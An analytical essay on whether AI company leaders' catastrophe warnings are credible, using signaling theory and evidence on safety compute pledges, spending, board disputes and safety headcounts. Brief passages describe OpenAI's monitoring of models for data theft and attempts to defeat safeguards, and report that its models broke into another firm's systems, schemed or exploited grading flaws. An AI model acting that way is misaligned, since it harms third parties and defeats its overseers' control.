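A warning from a leader who would gain from strict rules is vague, because it could mean any level of danger across more than half the scale. The same warning from a leader who would lose from such rules puts the danger in roughly the top seventh. Much of the disagreement over whether AI executives mean what they say is about whether they would gain or lose from strict rules.

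A warning can tell outsiders more when it compares kinds of danger. Wolitzky describes a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and simply wants a sale. The buyer should ignore general praise of the goods, but she can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an executive who exaggerates the overall danger could still be truthful about whether misuse or loss of control is the greater worry. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, since they need a sender who doesn't care which message he sends. An AI executive probably would care, because rules against misuse, for example, might hurt rivals with open-weight models more than they hurt him.

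A listener can sometimes also learn more by comparing several speakers. In one of Wolitzky's examples, two advisers tell the truth because the listener will do something they both dislike if their stories differ. This method fails if the advisers can coordinate. It may therefore not apply to the position Amodei, Altman and Musk shared in September 2026, because Altman and Musk spoke after Amodei had published his essay and could have matched their statements to it.

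Other economists study claims that people can withhold but cannot falsify. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between such claims and cheap talk, where people can lie but lying has some downside for them. Senate testimony and prospectuses are examples. Podcast remarks are close to pure cheap talk, while audited figures for safety compute, if they existed, would be nearly impossible to falsify.

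### Costly signals

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025) point out in *Undermining Mental Proof* that when listeners suspect everyone of lying, they dismiss even those who tell the truth. A sincere speaker therefore has a reason to do something that an insincere one would not.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how education can help employers identify productive workers. In its example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and an employer can't tell them apart when hiring. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by getting the education, so he takes the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with it, so he gets it. The employer's guess about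 each worker is right, even though the education didn't make any of them more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would have the same effect.

The signal works because workers who have the hidden quality can send it more easily. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

For AI firms the hidden quality is concern about catastrophe. An act reveals it when the act costs a concerned firm less than the reward for being believed and costs an unconcerned firm more. Here is an invented example:

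| Act | Cost to a concerned firm | Cost to an unconcerned firm | Reward if outsiders believe it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaying a release | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Giving a speech | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

The concerned firm gains 4 by delaying a release, while the unconcerned firm would lose 5. Only the concerned firm delays, so outsiders can infer concern from a delay. A speech warning of catastrophe would earn either firm 9.9 if people believed it. Both firms therefore give the speech, people stop believing it, and the reward disappears.

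Both firms might lose 15 in revenue from the same delay, but if the concerned firm values the reduction in risk at 9, its net cost is 6, less than half the other firm's. Wojtowicz and DeDeo distinguish signals that work through different costs from signals that work through different benefits, and a delay fits either description.

The result depends on the reward. If a reputation for safety won enough large corporate customers to be worth 20, the unconcerned firm would delay too, and outsiders could no longer infer concern from a delay. If the reward were only 5, neither firm would delay, so outsiders would be wrong to infer that neither was concerned.

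Unlike AI executives, Spence's job seekers also enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Executives address the same audiences for years, so breaking one promise can make the next less credible. This gives them somewhat more reason to be honest than the model of a single speech implies.

Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose, from "indices", which they can't alter. A leader's old statements are a kind of index. Altman wrote his 2015 blog post before OpenAI existed, so he had no product to promote with it, although he may already have been thinking about founding the company.

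### The delayed release of Claude

The best-known attempt to apply this theory to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It defines a costly signal more broadly than Spence did, as a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. A public promise can therefore qualify, provided somebody would punish the firm for breaking it.

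Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a system card, a document describing a model's risks and how the company tested for them, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The three researchers considered Anthropic's delay the more successful signal. They argued that Anthropic, by giving up possible revenue, had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

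Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot can separate a concerned firm from an unconcerned one only if Anthropic expected the delay to be expensive. Few people had predicted that ChatGPT would become a sensation within weeks of its release in November 2022, so the delay may have looked much less expensive beforehand than it does in hindsight. A young company might also hold back a chatbot because it lacks the computing power to serve the public, or because it hasn't decided whether to sell to consumers. An unconcerned firm would also have waited for reasons like these, and outsiders can't easily rule them out.

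Most outsiders seem to have learned of the delay only afterwards, which favours CSET's interpretation, because a firm has little reason to fake a sacrifice that nobody can see. But those outsiders then had to rely on Anthropic's own account of why it waited.

Anthropic's restraint may not have lasted either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a critic's charge that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic abandoned this position with Claude 3 Opus and its successors. Even if the delay was a real sacrifice, it is mainly evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted in 2022.

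A more recent case has clearer costs. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by itself, and withheld it from general release. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes the 244-page system card Anthropic published for the model anyway. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 vetted cybersecurity partners, according to The Next Web. It had an established business by then, so its loss of revenue is more plausible than it was with the first Claude. But announcing that a model is too powerful to release is also very effective advertising, so Anthropic had more to gain than it did with the first Claude.

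The Next Web reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk. No American company had received that label before. The refusal plainly harmed Anthropic, but it is stronger evidence of the company's views on surveillance and weapons than of its fear of extinction. Spence similarly noted that education can be a signal for some jobs and not for others.

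### The study and OpenAI's board

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a syndicated New York Times story, reports that in October 2023 Altman told her the paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's data collection at the time. Toner called the paper merely academic and offered to write the board an apology. Altman accepted, then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her.

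People with knowledge of the calls said Altman also told other directors that Tasha McCauley, another board member, wanted Toner removed. McCauley called this "absolutely false", while OpenAI said Altman remembered the conversations very differently. On 16 November the board voted to dismiss Altman. Within a week he had a deal to return, under which Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board.

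The paper was only one of several grievances. The directors had already clashed with Altman over three empty board seats, and Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty in an interview covered by Fortune (2024). The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports a claim that he pitted directors against one another to force her out. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted by Willison (2023), thinks the paper was a pretext. He argues that without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority and could have used it to appoint allies.

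If Gwern is wrong and the paper itself upset Altman, this suggests that he valued OpenAI's reputation for safety highly. That reputation is part of the reward in the invented example. A large reward makes a costly signal more tempting both for a sincere firm and for one that only wants to look sincere.

### Costs that come due later

CSET sorted signals by when the sender pays for them, using a scheme from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

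| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for an AI firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | At the start, whatever happens next | Building facilities to test models |
| Installment | Repeatedly, in the future | Letting outsiders check how it uses its chips, year after year |
| Reducible | At the start, but the firm can earn some of it back | Research into more interpretable models |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |

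CSET classed the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic would lose revenue over time. Reducible costs are harder to interpret, since research that makes a model easier to understand may also make it easier to sell. A firm that ties its hands faces a penalty, usually to its reputation, if it breaks a promise. OpenAI tied its hands in 2023 when it promised 20% of its compute to safety research. Firms also do this with pause pledges, in which they promise to stop if a model's risks pass a stated threshold. Such promises work as signals only if an audience will notice a breach and care about it.

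*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two problems with such signals. The paper is about how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to companies.

One problem is the "power shift." A penalty that would hurt today may look trivial to someone about to gain enormous power, so a promise-breaker can behave well until then. Outsiders most need an AI firm's promise to hold at that moment, and years of keeping easier promises are only modest evidence that it will.

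The "type shift" problem is that a firm's intentions can change, because new people take over or because success changes the people already there. OpenAI replaced most of its board within days in November 2023, which made any assurance that depended on the old directors' judgement much less reliable.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of commitment to ethical behaviour signal ethical intent only if the firms that make them reliably behave better than other firms. She adds that firms can send undemanding signals without changing much of what they do, but that more demanding signals may be incompatible with staying competitive.

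### Lobbying

A leader's warnings may be cheap talk, with no bearing on what the firm does. They may also be the spoken part of a costly signal, which the firm backs with sacrifices that an unconcerned rival would not copy. Critics of the industry often have a third reading in mind, lobbying, in which leaders warn of catastrophe because the warnings help their firms.

Warnings could help large developers by persuading legislators to pass rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. Warnings might also impress customers and investors, because a product capable of causing a catastrophe would have to be powerful. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

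In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a lobbyist has a large bias, b, towards alarm. His warning may be true, and he may believe it, but he would give it in any case. Money spent on lobbying doesn't make the warning a costly signal of concern, because a firm that expected to profit from a law would spend the money whatever its leaders believed.

### Sincere but trapped

A leader may also believe his own warnings and do little about them because a firm that acts alone would fall behind its rivals. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams compete for a prize. A team that skips safety precautions works faster but may cause a disaster, in which case it loses everything it has won.

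Suppose the prize is 100, skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Leaving aside small running costs, these are a firm's average payoffs, adjusted for how quickly it finishes:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
| Firm skips them | 75 | 37.5 |

The firm earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. If both firms skip them, each earns 37.5 instead of the 50 it would earn if both took them.

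At this speed advantage, Han and colleagues find that individual and collective interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, firms in the model settle on safety on their own, and below it both firms do better by racing. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would fall below the range, but a disaster in the model harms only the firm that caused it. A real catastrophe would also harm the careful firm and everyone else, so restraint would be collectively better at much lower probabilities.

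Han and colleagues then let teams make safety pledges, which took effect only if both sides agreed. Teams faced a penalty for breaking a pledge but not for refusing to make one. This made safe conduct considerably more common in the range where the two interests conflict. A sincere but trapped leader should therefore want enforceable agreements and be willing to sign one if rivals do. Amodei's September 2026 essay fits this pattern, since he committed Anthropic only to the step that didn't depend on rivals.

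This reading is convenient for executives because they can blame competition for almost any failure to act. But competition is a poor excuse for neglecting steps that would barely slow a firm down, such as publishing how much compute it uses for safety.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | Safety spending | Pledges under pressure | After an incident | Binding law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
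| Cheap talk | No higher than at similar firms whose leaders don't warn | Drops them once they cost something | Reassures the public and resumes on schedule | Favours regulation in general, opposes specific bills |
| Costly signal | Higher than at similar firms, including on work that brings in no revenue | Keeps them at a visible loss | Pauses by itself and accepts the cost | Supports laws that bind it, whether or not they bind rivals |
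| Lobbying | Modest, and mostly on work that the public will see | Keeps them while legislators are watching | Cites the incident, especially a rival's, as a reason for rules | Supports laws that burden rivals more |
| Sincere but trapped | Somewhat higher, and rises if rivals spend more | Weakens them if rivals don't match them, and offers to restore them if they do | Pauses briefly and asks rivals to join in | Supports laws that bind all competitors, even at a high cost to itself |

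Low safety spending and broken pledges don't show whether a warning is cheap talk, lobbying or the sincere view of a leader who feels trapped, because both are consistent with all three. Outsiders can learn more from what the firm asks for when it breaks a pledge, since a trapped leader ought to be able to name what rivals would have to do for the firm to restore it.

Support for binding law is consistent with every explanation of the warnings except cheap talk, so it matters which firms the law would burden. If a bill exempts small developers and puts its heaviest duties on the largest, a large firm that supports it is probably not trying to hurt small rivals, though it may still hope to prevent a stricter law. Opposition can be more revealing than support. A leader who warns of extinction and then fights a law that would bind all his competitors equally can't blame competition for his opposition,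 although he might reasonably object that the bill is badly drafted or that foreign firms would escape it.

A short pause after an incident is also ambiguous. A firm may stop because its leaders are frightened, or because its lawyers are worried and a few days' delay does the business little harm. A long pause that rivals don't join would be strong evidence that a leader is sincere, because the firm would lose ground to them. But a firm trapped by competition couldn't sustain such a pause even if its leader were sincere, so the lack of one doesn't show insincerity.

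Some leaders will fit more than one row. A leader who fears human extinction may still prefer the version of a bill that hurts his rivals most, in which case his support would be both sincere and self-serving.

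## How much compute and money do the firms give to safety?

In July 2023, five weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to work on controlling superintelligent AI. The promise was hard to check even though it included a number, and OpenAI gave itself until July 2027 to keep it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI pledged to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years on finding ways to steer AI systems much smarter than people. It announced the pledge along with a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on the problem, and admitted that it had no solution.

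OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. That month, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. According to the sources, the people making these decisions included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who had signed the extinction statement.

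All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had a grievance. Five said that the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence in the company, while one said that the team had been short of compute from the start. But they agreed that the team had lacked compute, and Leike supported them under his own name when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

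According to an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, as reported by Tech Brew, the team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. If that figure is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power would be smaller. For example, if each of the team's chips did a third of the work of OpenAI's newer ones, 2% of the chips would provide only about 0.7% of the computing power.

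OpenAI answered most directly in a 2024 letter to US senators. It wrote that the commitment had always been to safety efforts across OpenAI, "not just to a specific team", and that the company was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports the claim about scope. OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research but also said it expected many teams to contribute.

But the letter also changed the purpose of the compute, from aligning superintelligence in 2023 to "AI safety" in 2024, which can include work that OpenAI would have to do for any product. Altman has since used even looser terms, telling the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

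### How much did OpenAI promise?

OpenAI's promise covered only the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. It was unclear whether this included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. "Over the next four years" was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

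The differences are large. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that OpenAI's compute triples every year. If the July 2023 stock counts as 1, the company has 1, 3, 9 and 27 in the four years, or 40 in total. The table gives the promised compute as a share of all the compute OpenAI has in each year.

| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
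| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of all its compute each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

OpenAI's pledge amounted to 5% of its 2023 compute stock each year. A casual reader could easily think it had promised 20% of all its compute each year, which would have been forty times as much.

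Epoch AI's *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI* estimates that OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year from July 2023 until then, the promised fifth of its July 2023 stock would have been equivalent to about 22,000 H100s, or 1.3% of the end-2025 total.

The Superalignment team existed for about ten months, all in the first year. Its reported 1% to 2% is far below 20% and also below 5%. The *New Yorker*'s figure may be a share of the compute OpenAI had at the time. If so, and if OpenAI's compute was tripling every year, it averaged about 1.6 times the July 2023 level during those months, and the team received between 1.6% and 3.3% of the July 2023 stock, which is still below 5%.

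Only the back-loaded schedule is consistent with the reported share, but it would be consistent with almost any share, because it lets OpenAI leave nearly everything to the last year. Even the entire 20% would be only about 0.7% of the fourth year's compute.

The reporting is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders did not treat the team's work as urgently as the announcement implied. It is much weaker evidence that they broke their promise, since other teams' work may count towards it and OpenAI still has time to keep it. A firm that wanted to commit itself firmly would have said which work counted and how much it would spend each year.

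The timing loosely fits the idea that warnings and investment move together. OpenAI made its pledge within weeks of Altman's warning, and his tone softened late in 2023, around when most of the sources say the team's access to compute got worse. But the boardroom crisis explains the worse access more simply. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about compute.

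### What OpenAI spends on monitoring

OpenAI gave a newer figure on 18 August 2026, when it announced a temporary training pause and tighter controls on its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. The match with the 20% in the 2023 pledge is coincidental.

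Inference means running a model rather than training it. Research uses a lot of inference, because in reinforcement learning a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI now runs detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong.

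OpenAI's safety monitoring system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the model can use tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. It also covers all inference with tools by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its compute this amounts to.

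The 20% could represent a small or a very large amount of compute, depending on what share of its inference OpenAI monitors. Monitoring 10% of inference compute would add 2% to the company's total inference compute, and monitoring 50% would add 10%. OpenAI also uses compute for work other than inference, so the increase in its total compute would be smaller. If inference takes up half of the total, monitoring adds between 1% and 5% in these two cases.

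This is better evidence of investment than the 2023 pledge because OpenAI is describing a system it already runs. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers. The monitoring also doesn't make models more capable, so there is less doubt than usual that it counts as safety spending. But OpenAI expanded it after its own models broke into another company's systems. A firm with no fear of human extinction might also spend heavily to prevent a repeat, if only because of the lawsuits.

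If monitoring counts as "AI safety", OpenAI could plausibly use it to meet the 20% pledge without giving any more compute to the kind of research it set up the Superalignment team to do. The monitoring falls in the fourth year of the pledge, when the whole 20% would come to about 0.7% of OpenAI's compute on the assumptions above.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's share sale made it disclose far more about its compute than OpenAI has, though very little of the disclosure concerns safety. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

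Gan calculated from the same prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 73% in the first half of 2026, went to uses such as research, model development, Anthropic's own use of Claude and free users.

These two accounts don't match exactly. If $2.4 billion was 27% of the total, Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute, which is less than the $9.7 billion that Kahn gives for research alone. But in both accounts, Anthropic spends several times as much compute on other things as on serving paying customers.

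The accounts don't separate safety from the rest of the 73%. In its prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and explains that it budgets for the whole pool, not for each kind of work separately. The only figure for safety is Anthropic's estimate of about 6% of research and development compute in one week of July. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development, which is work led by AI systems, took about 12% in the same week. Amodei says such work "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", yet Anthropic was using about twice as much compute on it as on safety that week, although the two categories may overlap.

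Combining the 6% with the accounts gives rough estimates of safety's share of compute and what it costs. If research and development takes 73% to 80% of Anthropic's compute, safety takes 4.4% to 4.8%. Safety compute would cost about $0.4 billion to $0.6 billion over six months, which is 6% of $6.5 billion to $9.7 billion. These estimates assume that one July week was typical of the half-year before it, which nobody outside the company can check, and that safety compute costs the same per unit as other compute.

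Half a billion dollars is a lot to spend on research that mostly brings in no revenue, though it is about 3% of what Anthropic earned in those six months. The company could clearly afford more, as it had $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz, but it can't turn that money into more compute immediately. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing, Kahn reports, and buys most of its compute well before using it. For the next few months, more compute for safety has to mean less for customers or capability research.

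Anthropic seems willing to withhold compute from customers. The company says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and it describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Gan infers from this that it sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep research going. This sacrifices revenue, but not necessarily for safety. A company racing to build the strongest model would do the same, and distinguishing the two motives would require knowing how Anthropic divides its research compute between safety and other work.

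The trend is not very encouraging either. The minimum share of compute spending that did not go to serving paying customers rose from 62% in 2025 to 73% in early 2026, as Amodei was writing that real danger had come considerably closer. If safety kept a constant share of research, its compute would have grown, but so would the compute for making models more capable, which creates the danger.

Anthropic expects its figures to change if the leading developers agree to slow down together. A leader who sincerely feared catastrophe but was constrained by competition would say the same, and outsiders could check it. If rivals do coordinate and the 6% barely changes, competition was not the main reason it was so low.

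### The OpenAI Foundation and the other developers

Funding for safety can also come from outside a lab's research budget. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, would commit $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to technical work on "AI resilience". OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each.

Even a small part of $25 billion would be large by the standards of safety research. But the foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, so it can give more when OpenAI's business does well. Its grants don't take chips away from capability research or delay a release. "Resilience" can also cover ordinary fraud and hacking as well as catastrophe. The commitment is best treated as philanthropy, and as weak evidence of what OpenAI itself will give up for safety.

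A safety share for Google DeepMind or Meta would be hard to interpret, since even their total compute is uncertain. The chips belong to the parent companies, and Epoch AI considers it unclear how much the two labs use. It knows much more about xAI's data centres, but you can't tell what runs in a data centre from its size. The figures above come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders both called for a slower pace in September 2026, so we can't use them to tell whether a firm with a dismissive leader, such as Meta, spends less.

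### How much would be enough?

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The 5% safety share in Gan's model is only an assumption.

The percentages also have different denominators, so the table converts them. The 5% is a share of all compute, including what customers use, while Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute only.

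| Figure | What it is | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | The company's estimate | 6% | 4.4% to 4.8% |
| Gan's starting point | A modelling assumption | 9% | 5% |
| Bengio and colleagues | A proposed minimum | 33% | 18%, on Gan's split |

The last row equates a third of the budget with a third of the compute, which is only approximately right because budgets also pay for staff. Anthropic would have to multiply its safety share by more than five to reach a third. Bengio and colleagues also included ethical use in their third, and some of that work has little to do with catastrophe.

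Whether a larger share would do much good depends on how safety research responds to compute. In Gan's model, half of what a lab learns about safety at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If s is the share of all compute that goes to safety, the speed of learning relative to the starting point is

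½ + ½√(s / 5%).

If safety research received 18% of the lab's compute, the share that corresponds to Bengio's proposal, it would have nearly four times its previous share, and safety researchers would learn about 46% faster.

That can still matter a lot if the danger is high. Gan considers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing top human experts in nearly everything. He uses a 75% chance of losing control during this period, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25%. Both figures are assumptions in his model, which provides no evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

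A firm can find the extra safety compute in two places, and the table shows what happens in the model with each.

| | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers give up compute | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% | None |
| Research gives up compute | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% | 1.2 months |

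The row in which the compute comes from research assumes that customers couldn't use more compute even after the 18 months, so delay harms them less. Timing matters more than either choice, because safety knowledge gained early reduces the risk from then on. If the lab starts by putting over a third of its compute into safety and reduces that share later, the whole increase can come from customers' compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, the top of Amodei's range, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

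The delay is the most useful number for judging executives who blame competition. In Gan's model, a lab can nearly triple its safety share at the expense of capability research and reach each milestone at most about five weeks late. Each percentage point adds only 0.11 months (a little over three days), partly because halving the compute for research slows it by less than a third, and partly because the lab's stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. Even if research speed is assumed to be proportional to compute, the delay under Gan's formula is only about 0.15 months per point.

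Avoiding a five-week delay might matter a great deal to a company with a rival just behind it. The model includes only one lab and no rivals that can react, and it represents competition as a fixed 12-month limit on how far the lab may fall behind. Even so, a leader who believes in a 25% chance of catastrophe would need a very good reason to refuse the first few days of delay. Competition is a much better explanation for why a firm won't stop than for why it gives safety 6% of research compute instead of 10%.

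Gan also asks whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. When capability research has more than about 64% of compute, taking some of it away causes so little delay that the safety compute should come from research, however useful it would eventually be to customers. Anthropic's 73% is above this threshold, but that figure also includes free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be below it.

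The AI Futures Project has proposed legal minimums for the compute that goes to customers and to transparent safety research, but governments have not taken up the proposal. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord and promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, but Gan notes that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety.

### Telling safety research from capability research

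A minimum share for safety would achieve little if companies could meet it by relabelling what they already do. Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The quantity of compute is verifiable because chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power. A cloud provider can also see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it can't easily tell whether the work is for safety.

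Even the people doing the work often have both safety and commercial purposes. OpenAI's list of alignment techniques from August 2026 includes teaching models to be honest about what they have done and stopping them from exploiting flaws in the tests that grade them. Both would help prevent a powerful system from deceiving its developers. They would also make a much better programming assistant, because customers who ask for working code don't want a model that has learned to cheat on tests.

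When safety work also makes models more capable, it is harder to choose a sensible minimum share of compute for safety. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work and measured how much worse a fixed split of compute would do than one chosen with full knowledge. The fixed split was at most 0.15 percentage points worse in his main comparison when safety work did not advance capability, but the gap could reach 5.9 points when it did. Safety work that advances capability causes less delay, so a regulator who knew about the overlap could have required much more safety work.

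The overlap also affects what the 6% means. Anthropic's staff decided which projects to label as safety on a best-effort basis. If they counted alignment work that also improves Claude, the company gave up less than 6% for safety. If they left out monitoring or security filed under another heading, it gave up more. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to let in could assess whether the company would have run individual projects anyway.

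## How many people work on safety, and what standing do they have?

Frontier developers publish almost no figures on how many people work on safety, though staff should be easier to count than compute. A company knows which team each researcher belongs to, but it has to estimate how much of its compute went to safety.

### What the firms disclose

In its survey for the 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list their technical safety teams and estimate how many full-time researchers and engineers each had, counting each person only once. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), from longer-term research.

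Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center. The center works on product safety, so the figure may not include anyone who works mainly on catastrophic risk.

OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta named two. None of the three said how many people these groups had. Google DeepMind answered other parts of the survey, but the published results show no answer from it to this question. xAI did not return the survey, and the Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

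Publishing headcounts would hardly help competitors, because they could learn more from OpenAI's list of projects. That list includes work on stopping models from scheming against their developers.

### Outside estimates

The broadest recent count is a rough estimate by Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff in total. That is at most 3.4% of the four firms' more than 11,000 employees.

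Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If both figures are part of the 373, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have only about 170 between them. The xAI figure is striking however safety staff are defined, because Musk has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity at 10% to 20%.

But the definition matters a great deal for the other firms. Mentat points out that alignment research, attacking models to find their weaknesses, content moderation and policy are different jobs, and the summary doesn't show which of them Olson included. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists just 15 full-time technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. OpenAI may have hired more people by March 2026, but a thirteenfold increase is hard to believe, so the two counts more likely cover different jobs. The 2025 analysis also relies partly on the labs' research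 agendas and publications, so it can miss people who publish little or work on safety only some of the time.

An insider's count is closer to the smaller figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

| Developer | Date | Safety staff | Jobs in the count | Share of all staff |
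| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Early 2024 | About 30 | AGI safety | Unknown |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | AGI safety | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety | About 0.5%, if it had 3,000 employees |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical safety | Unknown |
| xAI | By March 2026 | 2 or 3 | Unclear | Unknown |
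| Z.ai | Mid-2026 | 10 or more | Technical staff in product safety | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | March 2026 | About 373 | Unclear | At most 3.4% |

Only the two 2024 figures for OpenAI use the same definition, and both come from one former employee who was unhappy with the company. The four OpenAI rows are therefore not good evidence of a collapse followed by a large recovery.

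Safety researchers' share of total staff can also mislead. Mentat notes that OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so mostly by hiring salespeople, that share would fall by almost half with no safety researchers leaving.

### OpenAI's teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that its survey answer went out of date almost immediately. The answer listed Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders of the company's technical safety teams, but he left in July 2026, the month of the Index.

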